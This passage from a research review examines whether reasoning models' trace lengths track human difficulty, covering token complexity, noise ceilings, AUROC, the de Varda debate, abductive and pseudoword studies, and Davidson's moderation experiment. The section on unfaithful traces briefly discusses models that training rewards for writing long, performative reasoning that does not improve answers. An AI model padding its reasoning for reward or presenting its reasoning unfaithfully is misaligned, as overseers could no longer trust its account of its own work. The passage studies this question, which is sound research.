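The thresholds classified between 89.8% and 97.4% of responses correctly, depending on the model and the collection. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues chose each threshold using the same 31 responses they tested it on. A question that the model gets right with every prompt also counts as 100% correctly classified, although it provides no evidence of a threshold.

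There is also evidence that long responses can fail because they are long. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found a best length for each combination of task and model, and shorter or longer responses were less likely to be correct. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' theory that every extra step is another chance to go wrong. Lee and colleagues may not have seen accuracy drop at longer lengths because most of their prompts were designed to shorten the response, and their models, unlike R1 or o3, were not trained to reason at length. A threshold may describe well what happens when a model writes too little, but not when it writes too much.

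The different scores can disagree about the same attempts. Suppose a model tries the number-base puzzle eight times:

| Tokens | 300 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right |

The shortest correct attempt is 400 tokens. The token complexity is 1,000, because that threshold classifies every attempt properly except the lucky one at 400. Averaging the logarithms gives about 900. If the last attempt had run to 40,000 tokens instead of 4,000, the average would have risen to about 1,200, and the other two scores would not have changed.

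Lee and colleagues also compared token complexity with the lengths of the models' responses. For GPT-4o on one collection, the correlation between the question rankings from these two measures was at most 0.57 with any prompt. GPT-4o wrote more on the questions it couldn't answer without reasoning, but it also wrote long responses to many that it could. So even where a minimum length exists, the length of an ordinary trace is only a moderate guide to it.

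### Why these alternatives fail on moral questions

The shortest correct attempt and the token complexity both require an answer key, and the son's promise has none. If the researcher counts every verdict as correct, the shortest correct attempt is the shortest attempt, and even the briefest response passes the threshold, so both scores measure how little the model can write. If she counts only the majority's verdict as correct, they measure how much the model has to write before it agrees with most people.

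Yi and colleagues' definition allows for open-ended questions if someone can score how good each response is, but they restricted their work to problems with checkable answers. A moral version would need someone to judge which responses about the son were good enough, and people who disagree about the promise would probably disagree about that too.

Cutting the trace is easier to adapt to questions without an answer key. Instead of looking for the earliest correct answer, the researcher can look for the point after which the model's answer always matches its final one. This measures how long the model takes to settle on an answer, but a model can settle quickly on a bad one. For most moral questions, the researcher has only this measure and the average log length.

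### Correlation and the noise ceiling

Once each item has a score, the researcher can compare the scores with another measure of difficulty, such as human response time. The usual statistic is the correlation *r*. To calculate it, she rescales both measures to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplies each item's two values and averages the products. The result is 1 if the measures rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

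A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the score is bad, because the human times are noisy too. One person may take ten seconds longer than another over the same question because the phone rang. Psychologists describe the amount of noise with a number called reliability, which is the correlation they would expect between two independent measurements of the same items. The observed correlation is

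observed *r* = true *r* × √(human reliability) × √(model reliability)

If the true correlation is 1 and the model's score has no noise, the expected correlation between the score and the human data is the square root of the human data's reliability. This is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation any score could be expected to reach with those data.

To estimate the reliability, the researcher randomly splits the people who answered each item into two halves, averages the times in each half, and correlates the two sets of averages. She repeats this with many random splits. The result is too low, because each half contains only half the people. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If one measurement has a reliability of *R*, the average of *k* such measurements has a reliability of

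*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

For two halves, *k* is 2. If the halves correlate at 0.76, the full sample has a reliability of 0.86, and the noise ceiling is 0.93.

The same formula shows how much averaging can achieve. Suppose that a single person's response time has a reliability of only 0.05, that the true correlation between the model's score and human difficulty is 0.9, and that the model's score has no noise:

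| | Reliability of human times | Noise ceiling | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single times | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Averages of 64 times | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The model's score is equally good in both rows, even though the correlation is 0.20 in one and 0.79 in the other. Davidson's correlations rise in much the same way when he averages over groups of similar choices. We should therefore always check how many human responses went into each average before comparing correlations from two studies.

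Noise in the model's score also lowers the correlation, which is another reason to average several traces. If GPT-OSS-20B's average of 25 traces was almost free of noise, a reliability of about 0.56 for a single trace would explain its lower correlation of 0.41.

Reliability only shows that the human times are repeatable. If one item has a confusing layout, people in both halves of the sample will be slow on it, and the noise ceiling will be high even though some of the times reflect the layout instead of the judgement. If the researcher removed the effect of item length when she calculated the correlation, she should do the same for the ceiling. Otherwise the ceiling includes variation that she has already taken out of the correlation, and the model appears to fall further short than it does.

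### AUROC and sorting

When the goal is to pick out hard items for human review, correlation matters less than whether the hard items score higher than the easy ones. The AUROC measures this directly as the chance that a randomly chosen hard item scores higher than a randomly chosen easy one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two hard items have traces of 900 and 1,500 tokens, and three easy ones have traces of 400, 700 and 1,000. The hard item has the longer trace in five of the six possible hard-easy pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

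The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so taking the logarithm of a single trace's length doesn't change it. The researcher needs to label some items as hard by a separate standard, such as being in the slowest fifth of human response times. In studies that treat a long trace as a warning of a mistake, the AUROC instead compares wrong answers with right ones.

In practice, someone has to choose a cut-off and send everything above it for review. Suppose a platform has 1,000 moderation decisions, 200 of them hard, and a cut-off on trace length flags 70% of the hard ones and 20% of the easy ones. If the scores of the hard and easy decisions follow bell curves with the same spread, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.83.

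| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Easy | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The reviewers get 300 cases, of which 140, or 47%, are hard. Choosing 300 cases at random would give them only about 60 hard ones. But more than half of the cases they read are easy, and 60 hard cases never reach them.

The results also depend on how common hard cases are. If only 20 of the 1,000 decisions were hard, the AUROC would be the same, but the same cut-off would flag 14 hard decisions and 196 easy ones, so only 7% of the reviewers' pile would be hard.

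## Comparisons with human response times on problems with right answers

Giving people and models the same problems is the simplest way to test whether trace length shows how hard a question is for people. De Varda and four colleagues did this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2025. They found that models wrote longer traces on the problems that took people longer. The journal then published three letters criticizing the paper, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each.

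### The seven tasks

A preprint of the study covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published version covers seven tasks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Tianhong Wang, 2026) reuses six of these tasks and lists the numbers of problems and participants. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) reanalyzes the released data and gives the number of attempts at the seventh task, a set of visual puzzles.

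| Task | What people had to do | Problems | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Work out a sum such as 27 + 15 | 84 | 60 people |
| Arithmetic in words | Work out a sum such as "twenty-seven plus fifteen" | 84 | the same 60 |
| Syllogisms | Draw deductions from statements such as "all A are B" | 32 | 24 people |
| Logic | Judge whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 people |
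| Relational reasoning | Infer, for example, that Ann is taller than Cal because Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cal | 84 | 310 people |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judge causes in a short story | 144 | 58 people |
| Visual puzzles | Find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and apply it to a new grid | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

De Varda and colleagues compared people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens that DeepSeek-R1 generated on the same problems. They repeated the analysis with five other reasoning models that anyone can download. The released data also include DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training, as a baseline.

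### Within tasks and across them

A correlation within a task compares problems of one kind, showing, for example, whether the sums that take people longest also get the longest traces. Hu and Wang report that R1's correlations within the seven tasks averaged 0.57, so trace length accounted for about a third of the variation in human times on a typical task. The correlations differed widely between tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* reports 0.43 for syllogisms and only 0.27 for relational reasoning. When Hu and Wang ran OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models on six of the tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91.

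Noise in the human times probably doesn't explain the weak result for relational reasoning. Wang counts 20,052 human attempts at that task, more than 230 per problem, compared with only about ten per problem for arithmetic, the intuitive stories and the visual puzzles. The noise ceiling should therefore be highest for relational reasoning, where R1 did badly. Noise in the model data may partly explain the result, because the released data contain only one trace for each model and problem.

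To compare whole tasks, de Varda and colleagues averaged human response times and model token counts over the problems in each task. Across the resulting seven points, R1's token counts and human times had a correlation of 0.97. MIT News reports that people took the least time and models used the fewest tokens on arithmetic, and that both measures were highest on the visual puzzles.

The correlation of 0.97 across tasks is impressive but less useful than the correlation of 0.57 within tasks. It rests on only seven points, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.80 to above 0.99. The tasks also differ in much more than how hard they are to think about. A person answers a visual puzzle by editing a grid, sometimes dozens of times, while a sum takes only a moment to read and answer. Suppose people take about three seconds on each sum and three minutes on each puzzle, and a model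 uses about 100 tokens on each sum and 10,000 on each puzzle. Response times and trace lengths would then correlate strongly across the two tasks even if the model's trace lengths within each task were random. Someone who wants to sort moral dilemmas by difficulty needs to compare questions of the same kind, so the correlations within tasks are the relevant ones.

### Does the match show a shared process?

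Hu and Wang summarise the three letters and the replies. In the first letter, Marin Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike. In Dujmović's analogy, a bird and a car would both take longer to travel 100 miles than 10, but nobody would conclude from this that the car has feathers.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is real and needs an explanation. They said it holds at the "rational" level rather than the "algorithmic" one, which would require people and models to go through the same steps. At the rational level, both face the same problem with limited resources, so a problem that demands more work takes people more seconds and models more tokens.

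The reply largely concedes Dujmović's point, since neither side now says that the correlation reveals a shared mechanism. A measure of difficulty doesn't need one. For example, a family's gas bill is a fair guide to how cold the winter was because people use more heating in cold weather. Knowing this, we can predict that the bill will be a poor guide if the family is away in January. We have no similar explanation for trace length, so it is hard to predict where the match with human response times will fail, and success on arithmetic and syllogisms is weak evidence that it will hold for moral dilemmas.

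### Did the models learn how much to write?

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, raised an objection that matters more for measuring difficulty. Like Yue and colleagues, they suspect that models write more on harder problems because the training data had longer worked examples for them.

Vankov and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on six of the tasks under five conditions, which included removing the reasoning trace and setting the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Accuracy barely changed in five of the tasks. They also compared 12 sums with single-digit and double-digit numbers. People took longer over the double-digit sums, but the model used a similar number of tokens for both. They argue that if tokens served the same function as human thinking time, changing the number of tokens should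 have changed the accuracy, and the double-digit sums should have needed many more tokens.

They give an example of how a correlation can mislead. Researchers had used a benchmark called Brain-Score to rate how closely artificial networks resemble the brain's system for recognising objects. When others altered the images, they found that most of the networks' success in predicting brain activity came from the backgrounds, not the objects.

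According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues pointed in their reply to finer differences between arithmetic problems. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. Hu and Wang made the same comparisons with the two GPT-OSS models, in digits and in words, at three effort settings. The models wrote more on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. People were slower on the harder version in all eight human comparisons, and six of those differences were statistically significant.

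The 47 out of 48 result is weaker evidence than it appears. The effort setting hardly changed the token counts on arithmetic, so the three settings nearly repeat the same 16 comparisons. A model could also get most of the comparisons right from surface features of the problems. For example, a sum with three numbers looks harder than a sum with two, and a model that had learned to write more about longer sums would get that comparison right.

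Carrying is a better test because it is harder to spot at a glance: someone has to start adding the units to find out that 27 + 15 requires carrying and 23 + 14 does not. People were significantly slower on sums with carrying when the numbers were in digits, but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote significantly more on the digit sums with carrying, at all three effort settings. The smaller model reproduced this pattern less well. Hu and Wang argue that a general habit of writing more on hard-looking problems would not explain these details. But they don't report a direct test of whether carrying had a larger effect in digits than in words, for people or for the model. Two effects can be nearly the same size even when only one is significant.

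In distillation, developers train one model to imitate the reasoning traces of another. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with models distilled from it. The average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for R1 and 0.34 for the distilled models. This gap suggests that learning from examples is not enough to match human times as closely as R1 does, but distilled models are usually much smaller than their teachers, which may account for some of the gap. The correlation of 0.34 also suggests that imitation can produce part of the match.

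Vankov and colleagues showed that GPT-OSS-120B could answer most of these problems about as well with little or no written reasoning. On those problems, trace length can't show how much reasoning the answer required, but it can still show which problems the model treats as harder. Similarly, people take longer over 27 + 15 than over 3 + 4, even though most adults could get both right in a hurry. Extra reasoning may help more on harder problems. The abductive reasoning study found that higher effort produced more correct answers on the hardest third of its items.

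The exchange leaves open how the models came to write more on harder problems. This may matter little in mathematics, since a learned habit can be a good guide to the difficulty of problems like those in the training data. It could matter a great deal for moral questions, because a habit of writing more about medicine would lengthen the trace even on an easy case like the nurse's theft.

### Does an unfaithful trace matter?

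In the third letter, Y. Hu argued that a trace might be a performance, text that helps the model produce the tokens that follow without faithfully recording the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't have to be faithful for its length to reflect how much processing a problem requires, as Hu and Wang explain, and that people's reports of their own thinking aren't a transparent record either. Someone who talks aloud while doing a crossword may be wrong about how they solved a clue, but the time they took is still informative. De Varda had already told MIT News that the model's computation probably happens in an abstract form, not in language.

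This is a good answer if the objection is only that the words misdescribe the computation, but it is less convincing if the length can mislead too. Drawing on Hu's letter, Wang points out that training may reward features of the trace as well as the final answer. If longer reasoning earned more reward in training, a model could keep writing after the extra text stopped improving its chance of being right. A researcher who looks only at length can't tell whether the extra text helped the model reach the answer.

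Hu recommended changing the length of the trace and measuring how accuracy changes. Vankov and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, and the small changes in accuracy they found suggest that much of the text was unnecessary on five of the tasks. Hu and Wang found that correlations with human times also barely changed across effort settings. They think the carrying results limit how much of the trace can be performance, because they expect pure performance to follow obvious cues such as the length of the question.

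### Choosing the better explanation

The surface form of an arithmetic or logic problem often shows how hard it is. "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" is an easy argument, and a model might learn to recognise harder patterns without working through them. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Henry Arthur of the University of Trento therefore used abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation when the evidence doesn't prove any of them right.

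Each item gives the beginning and end of a short story and two accounts of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The choice is between Alec jumping up in front of everyone and his phone ringing during a performance. The intended answer is the phone, but the form of the question gives no clue to this or to how hard the choice is. The two accounts in each item differed in length by at most one word.

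Arthur collected answers from 120 native English speakers in the United States. Each saw 40 of the 160 items, so about 30 people answered each one. He told them to put accuracy first but to answer as quickly as they could. They were right 78.8% of the time.

Arthur removed the effect of question length from both the human times and the token counts. With one trace per item at temperature 0, the remaining correlations were:

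| Model | Correlation with human times |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning training) | 0.20 |

All eight correlations were statistically significant. Bigger models did not generally do better. GPT-OSS-20B (20 billion parameters) came second, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) and Kimi-K2 (one trillion).

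The human times had a reliability of 0.861, and Arthur calculates that GPT-OSS-120B accounted for 35% of the variation that any predictor could explain. If that reliability refers to the times before he removed the effect of question length, the adjusted times have a reliability of about 0.75, and the share rises to about 40%. In either case, the length of the best model's traces accounts for less than half of the explainable variation in how long people took on these items.

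DeepSeek-V3's results also make it harder to credit reasoning training with the match to human times. Its correlation of 0.20 came from ordinary step-by-step answers, and the gap between it and R1 could have been due to chance. Arthur's test may have missed a real difference, because it treated the two correlations as independent even though both use the same human times. Wang's results on the visual puzzles, however, suggest that reasoning training does contribute, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models and about zero for V3.

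People and models also tended to fail on the same stories. People were right 82.5% of the time on the items R1 got right and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing. An item that most people get wrong may be misleading as well as difficult, or its official answer may be open to dispute.

Of these tasks, choosing between explanations is probably the most like moral judgement. The son deciding about his father's care also has to weigh considerations that don't settle the matter by themselves. But each of Arthur's items has an official answer, and a person can choose it without caring about the events described.

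### Invented words

In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) found no general match between models' reasoning time and human response times. They used two Italian experiments with pseudowords, which look like real words but have no meaning. In one, participants saw the real word *alcolismo* (alcoholism), for example, and chose whether *enfi* or *mavinchi* was closer to it in meaning. In the other, participants saw a pseudoword such as *troganerio* and chose between two real words, such as *plotone* (platoon) and *assessore* (councillor). Each experiment had 50 items and 60 participants.

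These questions have no right answer in the ordinary sense. People still agreed more on some than on others, because parts of an invented word can resemble parts of real ones. Chen and colleagues measured the disagreement with a quantity called entropy:

*H* = −[*p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of people who chose the option on the left. *H* is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when people split evenly. It averaged about 0.87 in both experiments, which corresponds to a split of roughly 71 to 29. The choices were also repeatable, with reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.90.

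Chen and colleagues gave the same items to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, three times under each of two sets of instructions. They measured human difficulty by both entropy and human response time, and found no consistent relation between it and the number of reasoning tokens.

The models may have been responding to different features of the words than people were. A language model divides a word into tokens according to how often strings of letters occur, and these tokens often don't match the parts that carry meaning for people. Chen and colleagues give an English example from GPT-4o, which splits *glitter* into "gl" and "itter" but *glisten* into "g" and "listen". The second split breaks up the "gl" that *glisten* shares with other words for shining things. In the experiment with two invented words to choose from, neither reasoning model agreed with people significantly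 more often than chance.

The models' answers also varied between runs. On between 16% and 32% of the items, o4-mini gave the same answer in all three runs, while three coin flips all land the same way 25% of the time. If its answers were close to random, there is little reason to expect its trace lengths to show which items people found hard. Three runs may also be too few to detect a weak relation, since GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human times in Arthur's study became stable only after 19 traces per item.

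The result suggests that trace length can measure human difficulty only if the model responds to roughly the same features of the question as people do. If a moral dilemma is hard for people because of how a promise feels to the person who made it, it may be easy for a model that responds mainly to the financial details, or hard for a different reason.

### The same problem, solved and unsolved

All of these comparisons test whether people and models slow down on the same problems. Wang points out that they could do so and still behave very differently once a problem proves hard. One might give up early while the other carries on and still gets it wrong. Wang therefore used de Varda and colleagues' data to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The analysis covered six reasoning models and three tasks: the visual puzzles, the intuitive stories and relational reasoning.

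On the visual puzzles, people's right and wrong answers took about equally long overall, because two effects almost cancelled out. People answer easy puzzles quickly and usually correctly, which makes right answers faster. But among people who tried the same puzzle, those who solved it spent about 27% longer than those who failed. For models, both effects made wrong answers longer. Harder puzzles led to longer traces and more failures, and among models that tried the same puzzle, failed attempts also had longer traces.

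Converted to percentages, Wang's estimates for attempts at the same problem are:

| Task | Successful human attempts, compared with failed ones | Successful model attempts, compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive stories | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning, people and models analysed separately | 52% longer | 36% longer |
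| Relational reasoning, analysed together on shared problems | 60% longer | 39% shorter |

The human difference on the intuitive stories could be due to chance. The gap between people and models is statistically significant on all three tasks when Wang analyses them together, and the evidence for it is strongest on the visual puzzles, where the models failed most often.

On the relational reasoning task, the result depended on the method. In the separate analysis, Wang compared the models only with one another, and successful models wrote more. In the joint analysis, the much larger set of human times largely determined how long each problem was expected to take, and successful models then appeared to write less. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on this task, so a few unusual traces could change the result.

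People may spend less time on failed attempts because some of them give up. Among failed attempts at the visual puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Successful attempts took 27% longer than failed ones, but only about 13% longer after adjusting for the number of edits. The data don't identify the participants, so some of the quick failures may come from people who rushed through every puzzle rather than people who gave up on a particular one.

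Wang explains the difference through the value of continuing:

value of another step = expected improvement in the outcome − cost of the step

Suppose that solving a puzzle is worth £1 to someone, that another minute would raise her chance of solving it from 20% to 22%, and that she values her time at 5p a minute. The extra minute would gain her only 2p on average, so she should stop. On an easier puzzle, where the same minute would raise her chance by 30 percentage points, she should continue. A model might carry on with the first puzzle because its training penalized token use little or not at all, or because it overestimates what more reasoning will achieve. On the visual puzzles, failed traces contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length. On relational reasoning, failed traces contained more repetition.

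This makes a single long trace ambiguous. Suppose a model usually solves one puzzle in 1,000 tokens and a harder one in 1,260. If its failed attempts are about 26% longer, the gap Wang found between models on the visual puzzles, then a failed attempt at the easier puzzle also takes about 1,260 tokens. Someone who sees only the token count can't tell whether the model solved the harder puzzle or failed at the easier one.

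Wang's data can't show how often this happens within one model, because each model tried each problem only once. Attempts at the same puzzle can only be compared across models, and the model that failed may have been worse at that kind of puzzle. To avoid this, Wang proposes having the same model try the same problem many times with randomly assigned limits on its reasoning. If accuracy rises with the limit, the long failures may be part of a strategy that works on average. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra text does little to improve it.

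Averaging several traces reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. If the model fails on half of its attempts at the easier puzzle, its average rises from 1,000 tokens to 1,130, so the score still mixes the work the puzzle requires with unproductive reasoning. With a puzzle, the researcher can separate the two by checking the answers. But when a model writes three pages about the son's promise to his father, she has no answer to check, and she can't tell from the length whether the model was weighing a hard choice or reasoning unproductively.

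## An experiment on offensive posts, where no answer is correct

Comparing trace lengths with human response times doesn't require an answer key, so the method also works on questions where nobody can say which answer is right. Davidson, a sociologist at Rutgers University, used it on a content moderation task. People and reasoning models saw pairs of social media posts and picked the one that was more likely to break a hate-speech policy.

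### Choosing between two posts

The posts were images that looked like screenshots from X. Davidson built them from templates, so the same complaint about a referee could contain a racist slur, a homophobic slur, a generic insult or no insult. He ranked seven levels of language from harmless to racist, using offensiveness ratings from earlier research. The posts also varied at random in topic, swearing, number of likes and replies, and the author's apparent race and sex. There were 210,000 possible posts.

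Each of 1,854 American adults saw 15 random pairs alongside a policy from X, which forbids attacking people for their race, gender, religion or similar characteristics. This produced 27,810 choices. Davidson removed 739, nearly all because the person had answered within a second or taken more than two minutes. People averaged 32 seconds on their first pair and 13 on their last, so he adjusted the times for practice. He also adjusted them for each person's usual speed.

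Six reasoning models then judged the same pairs. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 were leading commercial models of 2025. Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 26B and Kimi-VL 16B were smaller models that anyone can download. The prompt asked which post should get priority for manual review under the policy, which is nearly the question people answered.

Davidson defined difficulty before looking at any times or traces. The closer two posts are in the ranking, the harder it should be to choose between them. The choice should be easy if one post contains a racist slur and the other is a harmless remark about boxing. If both contain the same slur, people have to look for smaller differences, so the choice should be harder.

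### Why input length and memory are unlikely explanations

Davidson's design makes it less likely that the models wrote more about longer questions or copied the lengths of examples in their training text. Replacing one slur with another can turn an easy pair into a hard one while the rest of the text stays the same. Every pair also had the same number of input tokens for Gemini and Grok, and Davidson adjusted for differences in token count for the other models.

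A model might also write more whenever a slur or the subject of race comes up. The table shows why this can't be the main explanation. It gives the average time or trace length for several kinds of pair, as a multiple of the figure for a harmless post beside a racist one:

| Language in the two posts | People's time | Grok 4's tokens | Qwen 3.5 9B's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and racist | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
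| Both harmless | 1.7 | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| Both racist | 1.4 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Homophobic and racist | 1.3 | 11.9 | 6.4 |

The reasoning trace was short when a racist post was paired with a harmless one and long when it was paired with another racist post. Two harmless posts also produced a long trace, although neither contained a slur. Trace length therefore depended on how the two posts compared, not only on what each contained.

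The models are also unlikely to have seen worked solutions to these invented pairs, which look nothing like the mathematics and programming problems developers usually use to train models to reason. Davidson claims only that memorisation is a less plausible explanation here. A model could still have learned a general tendency to write more when two options look alike. If so, the tendency isn't limited to posts with the same slur, because the models' average trace lengths still correlated with people's average times at between 0.72 and 0.88 across the 21 possible pairings of two different levels of language.

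### How much longer people and models took

People took 31% longer when the two posts were equally offensive than when they differed. The models' traces were 51% (Gemini) to 306% (Qwen) longer. Davidson suggests that the models may be overthinking, whereas people tend to stop once they have a good enough choice. He adds that the percentages can't show whether the extra reasoning was unnecessary.

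Some of the gap may arise because response times include looking and clicking as well as deliberation. The median choice took 11.4 seconds. If looking and clicking took 8 seconds and deliberation took 3, a harder pair that doubled the deliberation would raise the total by only 27%. Reasoning tokens don't include clicking, though the models use some of them to restate the task and describe the posts.

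For each model, Davidson also sorted the pairs into fifths, from the shortest traces to the longest. People took longer on each successive fifth, and 26% to 39% longer on the last than on the first.

Human times had a single peak. Davidson ran a statistical test for departure from a single peak on the models' trace lengths, and found such a departure in five of the six models, with Gemini as the borderline exception. Those five models' traces tended to be short when the posts were far apart in offensiveness, and long when they were equal or adjacent.

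The two peaks in the models' data could reflect a fast and a slow way of deciding or, as Davidson points out, a single process applied to a mixture of easy and hard pairs. The single peak in the human data is also hard to interpret, because people's times vary so much for other reasons that a 31% difference between two kinds of pair would not be visible in the overall distribution.

### Flagging one case or a kind of case

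For single choices, trace length correlated with human response time at only 0.15 to 0.19. The correlation was much higher when Davidson grouped similar pairs and compared the averages:

| Pairs grouped by | Number of groups | Pairs per group | Correlation, across the six models | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not grouped | – | 1 | 0.15–0.19 | – |
| Slurs, topics and authors' identities | 4,284 | about 6 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
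| Slurs and topics | 420 | 64 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Slurs only | 28 | 967 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

He also checked whether averaging alone could have raised the correlations. He sorted the pairs into random groups, using the same number of groups as each row of the table, and repeated this 1,000 times. The correlations stayed at about 0.14 to 0.19 on average, and no random grouping produced correlations as high as the real one. Averaging cancels noise in both cases, but random groups mix easy and hard pairs, so it also cancels the differences in difficulty that grouping by slur keeps.

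The results support using trace length to identify the kinds of choices that people find hard. If a model's traces are much longer on average for pairs of sexist posts than for pairs with one sexist and one racist post, a platform can be fairly confident that people also find the pairs of sexist posts harder.

A single long trace is much weaker evidence. If times and trace lengths follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.17 means that about 27% of the choices with traces in the longest fifth are also in the slowest fifth for people, compared with 20% of choices picked at random.

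That figure probably makes trace length look worse than it is, because only one person judged each pair and single response times are noisy. At each level of grouping, the models reached between about 80% and 95% of the noise ceiling, so the lower correlations for small groups come largely from noise in the human times. But grouping also averages the model's traces, and a platform that flags individual posts would have only one trace for each unless it generated more. To find out how well a single trace identifies a hard case, a researcher would need many people to judge the same pair.

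Davidson also calculated that the features he had varied, such as the slurs, topics and likes, explained 6.6% of the variation in single response times. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.26, which is higher than the correlation for any model's trace length. Anyone who knows which slurs two posts contain can therefore guess, without running a reasoning model, which pairs will be hard. Trace length would be more useful for real posts, whose features nobody has catalogued.

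### Where the models and people disagreed

Davidson also measured how often the models picked the same post as the person. On the fifth of pairs with the shortest traces, they agreed 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. On the fifth with the longest traces, they agreed only 51% to 63% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%.

This is more encouraging for flagging individual decisions. Suppose a model disagrees with people on 20% of all its decisions, but on 40% of the fifth with the longest traces. Reviewing that fifth would catch 40% of the disagreements, twice as many as reviewing a random fifth.

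But a disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake. If two posts are equally offensive, a second person might disagree with the first just as often as the model does. Davidson couldn't measure this because he had only one judgement per pair, so he warns against concluding that longer reasoning leads to worse choices.

Some disagreements also came from the order of the posts rather than their content. Gemma picked the first post in 61% of pairs and Kimi in 66%, compared with 49% for people, and both models favored the first post even when one post was clearly worse. A platform could detect this bias by showing the model each pair in both orders, however long the reasoning trace is.

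### What the extra reasoning was about

To see what the models were doing on the hard pairs, Davidson and two research assistants read 200 summaries of Gemini's reasoning, half about pairs with the same level of language and half about pairs with different levels. The readers noted which features of the posts each summary mentioned, and counted a feature if at least two of them had noted it.

When the levels differed, every summary mentioned the offensive language, and the explanation was usually brief. When they were the same, Gemini more often brought in other features. The topic came up in 95% of summaries, compared with 78% when the levels differed, and likes and replies also came up more often. In one case, two posts contained the same racist slur, and Gemini chose the one with 26 likes and an approving reply over the one with 2 likes because more people would see it.

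These summaries fit Davidson's explanation that a model looks for smaller differences when the main one is missing. He acknowledges that they could be rationalisations after the fact. The evidence also comes from one model, and from summaries instead of the full traces.

In one of the longest traces he reproduces, at 2,182 tokens, Gemini compared two posts that used the same generic insult, one about baseball players and the other about a basketball team's management. It classified neither as a violation of the policy. The trace then covers the authors' names and whether insulting players is worse than insulting managers, before Gemini chose the post with more likes. By comparison, Gemini used 637 tokens to choose a post with a racist slur over a harmless one about boxing.

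### Balance or moral depth

The basketball example suggests that a model can produce a long trace simply because the options are closely matched. Two sports fans used the same mild insult, and which of them used it more objectionably seems to have little moral importance. People also took longest, on average, over pairs in which both posts were harmless, where they had to choose one even though the two were almost equally inoffensive.

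The son's promise to his father is also a close call. He has strong reasons of one kind for keeping it and strong reasons of another kind for breaking it, whereas the two posts in Davidson's hardest pairs are similar in the respect that matters most. A measure that responds only to closeness would score both cases high, although only the son's involves a serious moral conflict.

Human response times are ambiguous in the same way. *Evaluating Risk and Benefit Sensitivity for Cognitive Treatments* reports an experiment in which people made ethical judgements about experimental treatments. Those who chose a treatment did so faster when it was more likely to cure the problem. The paper treats long response times as possible signs of conflict and as evidence of how strongly people prefer one option. So someone torn between two treatments might take as long as someone who barely cares which one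 the patient gets.

Davidson's task also differs from moral judgement because it supplies a rule. Someone who thinks X's policy is too strict or too lenient can still say which post is more likely to break it, and their answer shows how they read the policy rather than what they believe is wrong. The policy also nearly settles the easy pairs. When one post was much more offensive than the other, people overwhelmingly picked it, so "no correct answer" describes the hard pairs much better than the easy ones. Trace length may partly have measured whether the policy settled the comparison.

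Still, applying the policy requires moral judgement in places. For example, the policy doesn't specify whether a slur means the same thing when a member of the targeted group uses it. Gemini's summaries sometimes discussed this question, and it tended to prioritize posts by White users when both posts contained a reclaimed anti-Black slur. The experiment is better evidence about moral judgement than arithmetic or syllogisms are, because it involves values and has no answer key. But it provides little evidence about dilemmas like the son's, where no policy defines which considerations matter.

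### Sending long traces to human reviewers

Davidson proposes using long reasoning traces to select content for human review or closer scrutiny. He expects trace length to be most reliable for identifying kinds of difficult cases, but thinks it may also help find individual decisions on which a person would disagree with the model.

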